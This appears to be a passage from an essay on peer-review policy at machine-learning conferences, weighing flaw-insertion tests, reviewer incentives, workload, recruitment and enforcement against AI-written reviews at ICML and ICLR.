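A conference that accepted the first view, that reviewers' accuracy can be measured, would test what people and AI each judge well. It could insert known flaws into a sample of papers, with the authors' consent, and count how many flaws each finds. It would then leave to AI whatever it judges at least as well as people do, and perhaps ask people only about selected aspects of a paper, as Tan and colleagues propose.

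On the economic view, the conference should make reading worth the effort. ICML already gives its best reviewers awards and free registration, and its *Peer-review Ethics* allows it to reject all the papers of an author who submits low-quality reviews. But basing rewards on area chairs' ratings of reviews is risky. At ICML, reviews that were 1,000 characters longer received noticeably higher ratings, and a chatbot can add that much text in seconds. Peer prediction, which scores reviewers by comparing their reports with each other, would avoid such ratings, but reviewers who consult the same chatbot will agree without reading the paper.

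The attention view implies that reviewers should have fewer papers. Many of the ICML reviewers who admitted to doubtful AI use blamed their workload, and survey respondents often asked for lighter loads and papers closer to their expertise. But people may prefer to blame their workload than admit that they didn't want to do the work. A conference could test the workload explanation by giving a random group of reviewers two papers instead of five and measuring how many deliberately inserted flaws they find.

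The advice conflicts most clearly over recruitment. To cut each reviewer's load from five reviews to three, ICML would need about 13,000 more reviewers. Economists would expect many of these recruits to find reviewing especially burdensome and to be the first to let an AI do it. Submission fees would suit both views better, because they could reduce the load without adding reviewers.

Designers could also disagree about when to show reviewers an AI's assessment. Those who rely on measured accuracy would show it at the start if that led to better judgments. But a reviewer who sees the assessment first can simply reword it, so designers worried about effort would hold it back until the reviewer had submitted a report, as the ICLR trial did.

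Strict enforcement may also add to the workload that tempts people to use AI. ICML deleted fewer than 1 per cent of its reviews. If ICLR had deleted every review that Pangram's software classified as fully AI-generated, it would have had to replace nearly 16,000 reviews. At five reviews each, that would have taken about 3,200 more reviewers.
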